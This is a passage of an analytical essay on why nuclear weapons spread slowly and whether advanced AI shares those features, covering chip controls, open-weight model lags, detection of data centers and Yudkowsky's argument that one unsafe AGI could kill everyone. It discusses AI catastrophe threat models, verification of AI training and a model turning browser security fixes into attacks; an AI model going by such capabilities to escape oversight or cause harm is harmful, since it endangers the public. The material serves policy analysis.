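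Iran is a better test of how Libya's fate affected other states because it didn't have a bomb in 2011. Khamenei mocked Qaddafi that March for packing up his nuclear equipment and handing it to the West. Iran still made the 2015 agreement, but Libya's fate may have affected the terms, since Iran kept its enrichment plants. *On Nuclear War*, a paper from the Israeli research institute INSS, warned in March 2026 that if Iran's government survived the war, it might come to rely on nuclear weapons as its only deterrent.

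The effect of Ukraine's experience is harder to see. In a lecture published by Brookings (2023), Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, said that Russia's invasion could persuade other countries that they need the bomb. He also worried that Russia's nuclear threats seemed to have limited Western help. But he thought Ukraine itself was unlikely to build a bomb, because it still has no plants to make the material, depends on Western support that a weapons program would endanger, and had held off a much larger enemy without nuclear weapons of its own. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or NATO membership for its protection, but quickly added that it was not trying to build a bomb.

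Few people mention South Africa, Argentina or Brazil in this argument, though nobody has invaded them since they gave up their bombs or programs. None of them had a powerful enemy when it stopped, so their experience does little to reassure a government that does. The attacks on Libya and Ukraine have probably done the most harm to negotiated deals of the kind Mehta recommends. A threatened government has to believe that its rewards will last after it disarms, and in both cases a country that had made promises later attacked.

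## How much each explanation accounts for

Several of these explanations apply to the same states. For example, American pressure, the loss of foreign suppliers and the NPT all worked against a South Korean bomb, so crediting each with preventing one nuclear state would count South Korea three times. Dividing the path to a weapon into steps at least shows where the candidates stopped.

### Where the candidates dropped out

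The number of states that have built the bomb is a product of four numbers:

states that built it = states able to build it × share of those that explored × share of explorers that pursued × share of pursuers that succeeded

This is true by definition, but the result depends on whose counts go into it. The table uses four different starting groups.

| Starting group | Able | Explored | Pursued | Built |
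|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state, if nearly all could build a bomb | about 190 | 31 | 17 | 10 |
| States with enrichment or reprocessing plants | 31 | 22 | 17 | 10 |
| The CIA's list of June 1963 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| The CIA's list of 1975 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 2 |

The top row combines Bleek's counts with a generous reading of Kemp's view that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge. On that reading, most states that dropped out did so before starting a program, because only about one state in six looked into building a bomb.

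In the row for states with plants, the explorers are the twenty-two states whose plants had some military purpose or involvement. About 71 percent of states with plants explored weapons, 77 percent of those pursued them, and 59 percent of those succeeded, so no step dominates. These figures roughly combine two data sets, and they understate the importance of motives, which also affect whether a government builds such plants.

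The CIA's lists are more useful for explaining the shortfall, because they contain the states that people worried about. Of the eight states on the 1963 list, one (Canada) never seriously considered a bomb. Four (Japan, Sweden, Italy and West Germany) studied the option or did some early work, but never began a full national program. The other three (China, Israel and India) began one, and all succeeded. So neither technical failure nor military attack explains any of the shortfall in this group.

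Of the countries on the 1975 list, Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Libya, South Africa and Iran all pursued a bomb, but only Pakistan and South Africa got one. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt count as explorers. Spain counts as neither, because Monteiro and Debs don't include it among their twenty-seven countries. Rich countries mostly decided against the bomb before they had really started, while the later candidates more often started and then failed or gave in.

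That contrast depends partly on what counts as pursuing a bomb. If Sweden's weapons research and the joint project of France, West Germany and Italy count, six of the eight states on the 1963 list pursued a bomb and only three of them succeeded. Using the sixteen programs in the other version of Bleek's summary makes less difference, raising the overall success rate from 59 to 63 percent.

If all seventeen programs in Bleek's count had succeeded, there would have been seventeen nuclear-armed states. If all thirty-one states that explored the bomb had started programs and succeeded at the actual rate, there would have been about eighteen. Stopping before a program began and failing to complete one therefore look about equally important in limiting proliferation. But eighteen is probably too low, because the states that stopped early included Sweden and Switzerland, which had the kind of strong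 institutions that Hymans associates with success.

### What the statistical studies found

Singh and Way used statistical models to study why some states took steps toward the bomb and others didn't. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state takes a step in a given year if it hasn't already, and a related method that compares states at different stages. They found that proliferation was strongly associated with external threats, the lack of a security guarantee from a great power, the level of economic development and weak integration in the world economy.

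In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Jo and Gartzke analyzed which states had nuclear weapons programs separately from which states had weapons. They found that security threats helped explain both. Technical capability also helped explain which states had programs, and economic capacity helped explain which had weapons. NPT members were less likely to start programs.

Both studies support the security model, but they don't settle the role of domestic politics. Jo and Gartzke called claims about its influence on proliferation "much exaggerated." Way and Weeks (2012) disagreed, finding that dictators with few institutions to restrain them are more likely to pursue the bomb. If Hymans is also right, these regimes are the most likely to start a program but among the least likely to finish one. A study that measured only which states ended up with weapons could miss both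 effects, because they partly cancel out.

Including motives also improves forecasts. When PNNL tested its model on past cases, predictions were better with social and technical factors than with technical factors alone, though PNNL acknowledged that the model was not perfectly calibrated.

### Why ten successes can't separate the causes

In 2016 the political scientist Mark Bell tested how reliably the variables in this literature explain proliferation. *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight 2023) describes his three methods. He reran the statistical models with many different combinations of variables to see whether each result survived. He fitted models to some cases and used them to predict others. He used random forests, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits the data and can find complicated patterns that ordinary regressions miss.

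None of the thirty-one variables consistently explained or predicted proliferation. The models also made poor predictions for cases they hadn't been fitted to, improving little on a very simple model. Bell didn't conclude that the variables have no effect. A real cause can fail such a test if it works indirectly or is measured badly.

Solingen and Malnight think bad measures are a large part of the problem. Studies often test Solingen's theory about outward-looking coalitions by measuring trade as a share of a country's economy, but Park Chung-hee turned South Korea toward exports in 1964, when it still traded little. They have a stake in this argument, since Bell's thirty-one variables don't include the one they consider most promising. But their general point is sound, because trade figures can change years after the politics do.

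The more basic problem is that so few states have built the bomb. Suppose a data set follows 150 countries for fifty years. It has 7,500 rows, but a state gets the bomb in only ten of them. A model that always predicted no bomb would be right 99.9 percent of the time and explain nothing. Adding more years in which Canada doesn't build a bomb makes the data set larger but adds little information.

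Four yes-or-no causes can combine in sixteen ways, which is more than the number of states that have built the bomb. The causes also tend to occur together. By the late 1970s, Canada, Italy, Japan and West Germany all had American protection, open economies and NPT membership, and none built a bomb. A regression on those four countries could not show which of these three causes mattered.

In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) also identify problems with the data. The start and end dates of nuclear programs are ambiguous, but researchers rarely check whether their findings hold for other plausible dates. Studies also leave out prestige and the power of nuclear bureaucracies, which are hard to measure. Researchers often choose data sets for convenience, and Montgomery and Sagan use the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan to show the danger of relying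 on ready-made data.

Whether any state has built a nuclear bomb while in the NPT depends on when North Korea built its first. American intelligence thought in the early 1990s that the country probably already had one, when it was still a treaty member. No member has ever built one if North Korea instead got the bomb in 2006, after leaving the treaty.

Civilian nuclear power can both encourage and discourage proliferation. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used data on more than 2,000 cooperation agreements and found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that power programs increase a country's technical ability but also make a weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly.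 Both could be right, since the net effect may depend on how threatened a country feels and how much it relies on foreign suppliers.

The causes of proliferation may also have changed over time. Kaplow reached this conclusion in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) by fitting models to one period at a time and testing them on others. This makes the shortage of cases worse, because studying Britain's decision in 1947 may do little to explain Libya's in 1970.

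### One American policy, or little demand

Gavin's *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) treats many of these causes as parts of one American policy rather than ranking them. Gavin argues that since 1945 the United States has used treaties, security guarantees, sanctions and the threat of force to slow, stop or reverse the spread of the bomb. It has applied this policy to both allies and enemies, mainly to protect its own freedom of action, because even a small nuclear arsenal limits what a much stronger country can do to the state that has it.

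The policy would explain why Washington worked with Moscow against its own allies' nuclear ambitions, and why it both threatened those allies and offered them protection. The policy also continued after a state got the bomb. According to *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller shows that the United States pressed Israel, South Africa and Pakistan to keep their weapons hidden and untested. Rivals have less reason to respond to hidden weapons, and face less public pressure to do so.

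Gavin probably makes the policy sound more consistent than it was. Eisenhower and Kennedy both considered helping friendly countries get nuclear weapons. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the forum's reviewers, argues that Cold War strategy came first whenever it clashed with nonproliferation, as it did in Pakistan after 1979. American intelligence had already warned, in a January 1966 estimate that Lavoy quotes, that the superpowers "may not be prepared to give nonproliferation priority."

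Gavin's larger claim, in *To Stem the Tide* (Gavin 2015), is that many countries have both strong reasons and the means to build a bomb, and would do so if nobody stopped them. Mueller thinks the bomb has limited appeal and that efforts to control it have had only modest success. If Gavin is right, the small number of nuclear-armed states is a major American achievement. Mueller's view implies that the United States spent a great deal to stop governments from doing something most of them didn't want to do.

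States that Washington neither protected nor threatened are the best test of these explanations, and most of them never explored building a bomb. This favors Mueller's view, although many were too poor to build one. But West Germany and South Korea both explored building one when they began to doubt American protection. Mueller's view therefore best explains the many states that never explored a bomb, while Gavin's best explains a handful of threatened American allies, including some of the countries most able to build one.

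### How much was luck

Some outcomes depended heavily on one person or event. De Gaulle canceled the project with West Germany and Italy within weeks of returning to power. Australia's interest faded after Gorton lost office. If Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait, Iraq might have had a bomb by the mid-1990s, and without an informer, Taiwan might have got much further in the 1980s. If all five countries had built the bomb, there would have been fifteen builders.

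Luck also helped some states get the bomb. Pakistan might have failed without A. Q. Khan's Dutch centrifuge designs, and China's project might have stalled under a general less willing to protect its scientists. South Africa might have stopped sooner if Cuban troops had not arrived in Angola. Without these three, seven states would have built the bomb instead of ten.

These turning points were less decisive than they look, because other obstacles usually remained. West Germany would still have faced Soviet and American opposition after 1958, and Australia would still have had its American alliance.

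A simple calculation shows roughly how far luck alone could have moved the total. Suppose each of the thirty-one explorers had a 10-in-31 chance of building a bomb, independently of the others. The expected total is ten. Now suppose that in half of all possible histories conditions are calm and each state has a 5-in-31 chance, while in the other half they are dangerous and each has a 15-in-31 chance. The expected total is still ten, but totals far from ten are much more likely because the same conditions affect every state.

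| | Five or fewer builders | Twenty or more builders |
|---|---|---|
| Each state's luck is separate | 4% | 0.02% |
| States share some of their luck | 31% | 3% |

The chances are invented, and a different history could also have had more explorers. But the comparison shows that twenty nuclear-armed states would probably have taken something that affected many countries at once, such as an American withdrawal from Europe and Asia or a decision to arm friendly countries. Five would have been easier to reach, especially if the Cold War had been milder. We can't tell how likely either outcome was from the actual total of ten, because it is the result of a single history.

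### Which causes could have been missing

Another way to compare the explanations is to remove one at a time and ask which states would probably have built a bomb without it. The answers below are judgments based on the case histories, and "perhaps" marks the less certain ones.

| If this had been missing | States that might have built a bomb |
|---|---|
| American protection | West Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan; perhaps Italy and Australia |
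| American pressure on allies, with protection still in place | South Korea, Taiwan |
| Technical difficulty and bad management | Iraq, Libya; perhaps Yugoslavia |
| War and attacks on nuclear plants | Iraq; perhaps Syria and Iran |
| Sanctions, including the threat of them | perhaps Iran, and dependent states that never started |
| The NPT | hard to name any, though perhaps several after 1975 |
| Domestic opposition and lack of interest | Sweden; perhaps Switzerland, Canada and many others |

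American protection is the explanation with the longest list of named states, and without it the total might have risen to fourteen or more. Lack of interest probably held back more states than anything else, but it is also the hardest cause to imagine removing, because a world in which most governments badly wanted the bomb would differ from this one in many other ways.

The NPT, sanctions and attacks on reactors came too late to have much effect in the period Kennedy's forecast covered. Without them, the number of nuclear-armed states in 1975 would probably have been about the same.

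After that, the causes depended more on one another. Inspections needed other governments to punish violations, and sanctions worked best on countries that already relied on American trade or protection. Export controls gave intelligence agencies more time to find badly run programs.

Other causes could substitute for each other. If either American pressure or the loss of its French reprocessing plant would alone have stopped South Korea in the 1970s, removing just one would have changed nothing, and each, considered separately, would wrongly look unimportant. So the rows in the table can't be added up, and any percentage for the share of the shortfall due to the NPT, sanctions or guarantees would mean little.

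## Whether advanced AI shares the features that slowed nuclear spread

Some people now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to spread uncontrollably once someone can build it. The nuclear record is useful for judging such forecasts to the extent that AI shares the features that kept the bomb rare.

The spread of AI can mean that more countries use foreign models over the internet, run their own copies of them, or train models themselves. A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Setting the weights through training takes thousands of specialized chips, but anyone who has the weights can then run the model on far fewer. The table compares AI with the bomb on six features.

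| Feature | The bomb | AI | Effect on AI's spread, compared with the bomb's | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | highly enriched uranium or plutonium | advanced chips | can slow training, barely slows copying | fairly sure for the next few years |
| Cost of a given capability | McNamara expected a fall of two to five times | falls about that much every year | faster | sure of the direction, not the rate |
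| Copying and theft | every weapon needs its own material | a copy works as well as the original | much faster | very sure |
| Detection | secret plants are often hard to find | large data centers are visible, small ones aren't | similar for the largest projects, faster for small ones | unsure |
| Commercial value | none for the bomb, some for reactors | more than a billion users | much faster | very sure |
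| Builders | governments | mostly companies | probably faster | least sure |

### Chips and fissile material

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium." Sellers would need licenses, officials would check that the chips stayed with the licensed buyer, and a chip could report its location and shut down if someone smuggled it across a border. The paper argues that governments can count chips but not ideas, and that computing power largely determines what a model can do. It cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard tests.

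Advanced chips also come from fewer places than fissile material. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the processors' finest patterns, and three companies make the fast memory the processors need. By contrast, thirty-one countries have had plants that could make fissile material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, also considers the chip supply more concentrated than the supply of nuclear materials and equipment.

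Horowitz and Kahn reply in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI has no input that suppliers can reliably keep from others. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Better algorithms can also make up for worse chips.

Chip controls will probably leak, but nuclear export controls leaked too and still slowed the weaker programs. The bigger difference from fissile material is that chips matter much less once a model exists. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A state that steals a bomb design still has to find the uranium or plutonium for every bomb. Scarce chips could therefore hold back the training of leading models about as well as scarce fissile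 material held back the bomb, at least for some years, but they do little to stop people from running existing models.

### Falling costs and the models that follow

The cost of matching a given AI capability falls about as much in one year as McNamara thought the cost of a bomb might fall in total. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed test score falls about fourfold a year, with about threefold from better algorithms and another 1.3-fold from better hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calculates that, at a fourfold rate, work that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

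The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year, but the rate is uncertain. Barnett cites estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Small developers may gain much less than these averages suggest. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites an analysis that found a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and attributed all but about 2.6-fold of it to changes whose benefit depends on scale. If that is right, the computing power needed by someone with only a few chips would have fallen by about 9 percent a year.

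But small developers don't have to train their own model if a larger developer publishes the weights of one. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best "open-weight" models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The second state to build the bomb did so four years after the first, and the fifth did so nineteen years after the first.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that it roughly matched an American model from December 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. All these figures compare publicly available models, so the lag behind a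 company's best unreleased model may be longer.

Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones in hacking ability matters most for security. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a closed model from February. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the institute put the overall lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for a newer version of GLM.

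Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls such periods "adaptation buffers" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She thinks governments should use them to prepare for a new capability instead of trying to stop it from spreading. A few months is long enough to fix some software, but not much else.

Whether a lag of a few months matters also depends on what people want from AI. Horowitz and Kahn point out that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. A country slightly behind in AI may therefore be at a disadvantage, unlike a country with slightly older bombs.

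Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out when cheap models catch up. Let P(C) be a model's performance when its developer has effective computing power C, which counts better algorithms and hardware as well as more chips. A developer on a fixed budget sees C grow by a factor *a* each year, while a leader that keeps spending more sees it grow by a larger factor *b*. Starting from C₀, the gap after *t* years is

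P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

If performance has a ceiling, as a test score does, the gap shrinks to nothing in the long run. Without a ceiling, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of C.

The same two models can give both results. Suppose, as an invented example, that each fails at 8 percent of tasks today, and that the cheap model's failure rate halves every three years while the leader's halves every eighteen months. After twelve years they succeed at 99.5 and 99.97 percent of tasks, which are nearly equal rates, but the cheap model fails sixteen times as often. The cheap model has caught up if a single success is enough to cause great harm, but it may be further behind than ever in a contest between two armies or companies.

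AI of any given ability almost certainly spreads faster than the bomb did, but followers may still not catch up with the leaders.

### Copying and theft

The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on a portable drive. Pakistan needed years of work to use A. Q. Khan's centrifuge designs, and Libya got almost nothing from what it bought from his network, but someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) similarly contrasts fission, which needs rare materials, with models, which spread easily after release.

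Hendrycks and colleagues call model weights that anyone can download "irreversibly proliferated." They want companies to guard weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but think it implausible that companies could keep them from a rival superpower. Security that strong could take years to build and would drive away foreign researchers whom American companies need. Their nonproliferation policy is therefore narrower than the nuclear one. It is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, and they rely on threats of sabotage to restrain the great powers.

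Copying also makes the spread of AI models much harder to reverse. South Africa dismantled six bombs, and inspectors could check its account against the uranium that remained. Barnett points out that nobody can verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and a developer might have hidden one before inspectors arrived.

Stealing a model doesn't enable the thief to train the next one, and the stolen model soon falls behind newer ones. But it can still do everything it could when it was stolen. Ease of copying is the difference between AI and the bomb that most clearly favors faster spread.

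### Detection

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searched satellite images for data centers. It found every one that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A data center of that size needs large and unusual cooling equipment. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers therefore seems true only of large ones.

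Sales records help too. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for several very large hidden clusters, though powering one would be hard to conceal. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A large naval reactor could supply that, so a determined government might be able to run such a cluster without the public grid.

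Baker compares AI inspections with nuclear verification and is cautiously optimistic. The strongest inspection systems for nuclear treaties have had no known major failures, and states accepted intrusive checks once inspectors found ways to protect secrets. Under one American-Russian treaty, for example, inspectors counted warheads through a soft cover that hid their design. Baker thinks rules on large-scale AI training could be about as manageable to verify, if engineers first develop secure ways to check what chips are doing and governments set up a modest inspection system that they can strengthen later.

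Enriching uranium scatters tiny particles that inspectors can find some distance away, but training an AI model leaves no obvious equivalent. This may matter less than it seems, because inspectors have mostly learned of secret nuclear plants from intelligence agencies, and spies and whistleblowers could report a hidden data center too. By Baker's count, intelligence tips prompted the investigation in three of the four countries where the IAEA looked into secret sites. The fourth was Iraq after its defeat in 1991.

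Baker's optimism applies to training that needs thousands of chips, but the number of chips needed to reach any given ability keeps falling. If it falls threefold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. At the fastest rate Barnett cites, each tenfold drop would take seven months.

The largest AI projects are probably no harder to find at present than a secret centrifuge plant, so difficulty of detection doesn't yet make AI more likely to spread than nuclear weapons. Detection will do less to slow AI's spread as it becomes possible to train dangerous models in small buildings. Nobody knows how soon that will be, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

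### Commercial value

Lack of interest probably kept more states from building the bomb than anything else, and AI has no equivalent restraint. More than a billion people now use AI. Civilian nuclear technology was never adopted nearly as widely, and Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy.

AI also lacks the sharp line that separates civil from military nuclear programs, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) pointed out. Canada could export reactors for decades without wanting a bomb, but a company that trains a model to write better software will usually also make it better at breaking into software. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

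Horowitz and Kahn conclude that AI needs rules more like those for aviation, telecommunications and medicines, which govern technologies that many people already have. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that terrorists shouldn't have the most dangerous models, however useful AI is to everyone else. The two positions are partly compatible, since rules for ordinary uses can exist alongside tight controls on a few capabilities. But commercial demand makes such controls more expensive. A government that gave up AI would lose a growing part of its economy, whereas giving up the bomb usually saved money.

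But a few builders could meet the demand for AI. Cheap access to foreign models could persuade governments and companies not to train their own, much as cheap American fuel undercut Sweden's plutonium plans. Barnett recommends selling access over the internet instead of chips to many small buyers. AI's commercial value therefore makes its use far more likely to spread than the bomb, and the ability to train leading models somewhat more likely to spread than the bomb.

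### Companies and governments

Governments built all ten nuclear arsenals, but companies train most of the leading AI models. Horowitz and Kahn note that companies need customers and so have reason to make their models widely available. Some go further and publish their models' weights.

But a company has to obey its own government, while a sovereign state that wants a bomb can defy foreign governments. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from a handful of Chinese companies, including Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If China ordered them to stop publishing weights, the models anyone can download would probably fall further behind the leading ones.

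China's government drafted export controls on AI technology in October 2026. How much such controls slow the spread of Chinese models will depend mainly on whether they cover published weights.

The United States and China also dominate AI, much as the two superpowers dominated nuclear technology when they negotiated the NPT. Barnett thinks they could agree to restrain AI and bring in their allies. Companies build AI and compete for customers, which probably makes it more likely to spread than the bomb. That effect could reverse if both governments decided to stop the companies.

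### The same signs misled nuclear forecasters

Nuclear forecasters in the 1960s also expected costs to fall. They saw reactors with both civilian and military uses spreading around the world, and the Livermore experiment suggested that secrecy about bomb design was no longer much of a barrier. They were right about most of this, but many still wrongly concluded that the bomb would spread widely. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that it didn't mainly because most governments weighed the advantages and drawbacks and decided against building one.

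Low costs and easy copying likewise indicate how many governments, companies or groups could have a dangerous AI model, but not how many would choose to train one or publish its weights.

AI in general has already spread, so forecasters can no longer repeat the nuclear forecasters' mistake of predicting a rapid spread that doesn't happen. Eighteen years after the first atomic bomb, only four states had tested one, whereas more than a billion people use AI and anyone can download models only months behind the best. But these are mostly models that companies chose to sell or give away, so their spread is weaker evidence about whether a model would spread if its developer considered it too dangerous to release.

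Many governments wanted reactors and could still go without the bomb, because building one took work beyond what a power program needed. With AI, the useful and dangerous abilities often come in the same model weights, so a buyer who wants only the useful ones may get both.

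## What the nuclear record does to the argument that AGI will proliferate

The best-known argument that AGI will spread with disastrous results comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. He made it in a 2022 essay, "AGI Ruin," and he and his colleague Nate Soares made a similar case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In outline:

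1. Chips and algorithms improve, so building AGI keeps getting cheaper.
2. Many companies and governments therefore become able to build it.
3. At least one of them builds it without making it safe.
4. One unsafe AGI is enough to kill everyone.
5. So whoever is ahead has to stop everyone else.

The essay and the book differ on who should prevent a dangerous AGI from being built. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought the first group with a controllable AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act," a single action that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI models. He meant it as a rough measure of how drastic the act would have to be, not as a plan. The book argues instead that governments should agree on a ban. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from its online supplement, accepts that enforcing one might take military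 force.

### From able to built

The nuclear record gives little reason to doubt that many groups will become able to build AGI, since thirty-one states became able to build the bomb. Yudkowsky expected that within two years of the first group being able to build an AGI that could destroy the world, five more groups would be able to. Five more states took about twenty-two years to get the bomb after the first, but published AI models are already only months behind the best ones.

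The nuclear version of the argument failed at the next step, because twenty-one of those thirty-one states never built a bomb.

However, Yudkowsky's argument requires only one of the groups able to build AGI to do so. Nuclear restraint was a success compared with Kennedy's figures, but it still left nine nuclear-armed states, which would be a failure if even one were too many.

Some AI companies are also well past the stage at which most states gave up on the bomb. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many say openly that they want to build AI that surpasses people at every mental task. In the terms used for nuclear programs, these companies are pursuing AGI, not just exploring it. Ten of the seventeen states that pursued the bomb got it.

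### How often everyone abstains

Suppose *n* groups can build an unsafe AGI, and each abstains with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The chance that all abstain is *pⁿ*.

| Groups able to build | Each abstains with probability 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |

If twenty groups can build AGI and each has a 90 percent chance of abstaining, at least one will usually build it. For a 90 percent chance that none does, each group would need about a 99.5 percent chance of abstaining. About 68 percent of the states able to build the bomb abstained, and at that rate all twenty groups would abstain about one time in 2,400.

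Complete restraint becomes less likely over time. If each group has a 99 percent chance of abstaining in a given year, the chance that all twenty abstain for ten years is only 13 percent. Reducing the number of groups able to build AGI from a hundred to five would raise the chance that all of them abstain in a single year from 37 to 95 percent, which is a good argument for controlling chips even if the controls are imperfect.

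The formula assumes that the groups decide independently, but states' decisions about the bomb were linked. American protection covered many allies at once, and the NPT gave most governments some assurance that their neighbors weren't building the bomb. Suppose there is an even chance of a strong AI treaty, and that each of the twenty groups abstains with probability 0.99 if there is a treaty and 0.81 if there isn't. Each group's overall probability of abstaining is still 0.9, but the chance that all twenty abstain rises from 12 to 42 percent. If the groups always made the same choice, that chance would be 90 percent.

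Restraint by some actors could also tempt others to build AGI. A state that builds a tenth nuclear arsenal still faces nine others, but a company or government that built the only AGI might expect to dominate everyone else. The chance that all twenty hold back could then be lower than 12 percent.

### Builders who think their AGI is safe

Most governments that gave up the bomb expected its drawbacks to outweigh its benefits. A developer that thinks its AGI is safe expects to benefit from building it, and a warning about unsafe AGI doesn't seem to apply to that developer. If many developers judge the danger for themselves, the most overconfident one is likely to build AGI first.

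Yudkowsky and Soares answer that governments won't want superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, once they understand that it would kill them too. They concede that a government might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Many experts' estimates are close to that. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more, and the rest put it lower.

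The book's supplement also points out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because it knows that nobody would win a nuclear war. But North Korea did build them, so the example helps Yudkowsky and Soares only if building a superintelligence is more like firing a nuclear weapon than owning one. They think it is. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but none has fired one in war since 1945, so the record on use is far better than the record on possession.

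That restraint depends on a shared understanding of what the bomb does, which Hiroshima made plain. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that the risk of an AI accident is subtler and depends more on theory, and that governments may have to decide how to control a new technology before it has done any visible harm.

We can't tell from the nuclear record whether one unsafe AGI would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The world has survived nine nuclear-armed states partly because they deter one another. The arithmetic above applies in full unless other AI systems could contain a dangerous one, in which case the world might survive a few failures of restraint in the same way.

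### The plan to give up the American monopoly

The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, so it had four years to stop everyone else from building one. Some Americans wanted to do this by agreement and others by force.

The most detailed plan for an agreement was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which came from a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed a United Nations authority that would own all the raw material for bombs and run every plant with a military use. States could still operate power reactors. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would get them all if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

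President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the UN, and Baruch made it tougher. The Baruch Plan removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. Its first step was a survey of Soviet resources, when the United States would still have given up almost nothing. In June 1946 Baruch told the UN's atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead," as Williams (2005) recounts.

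Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. States would ban atomic bombs, destroy all existing ones within three months and punish violators under national law. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan, because any order of steps favored one side. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed Soviet targets to bomb. Stalin had been fully committed to a Soviet bomb since August 1945, and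 many American officials didn't want to give up theirs.

They do find one hopeful lesson for AI. Within a year of Hiroshima, a proposal that would normally have seemed absurd became official American policy, and even hard-headed officials supported it. But that support was shallow, and much of it disappeared when negotiations became difficult.

### The proposals for preventive war

Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favored using force while only the United States had the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot called for an ultimatum that the United States would bomb the Soviet Union's atomic plants unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, though known as a pacifist, also wanted the United States to threaten war. According to someone who heard him speak, Russell argued that two nuclear-armed superpowers were certain to go to war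 sooner or later, and that the only way to prevent this was to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

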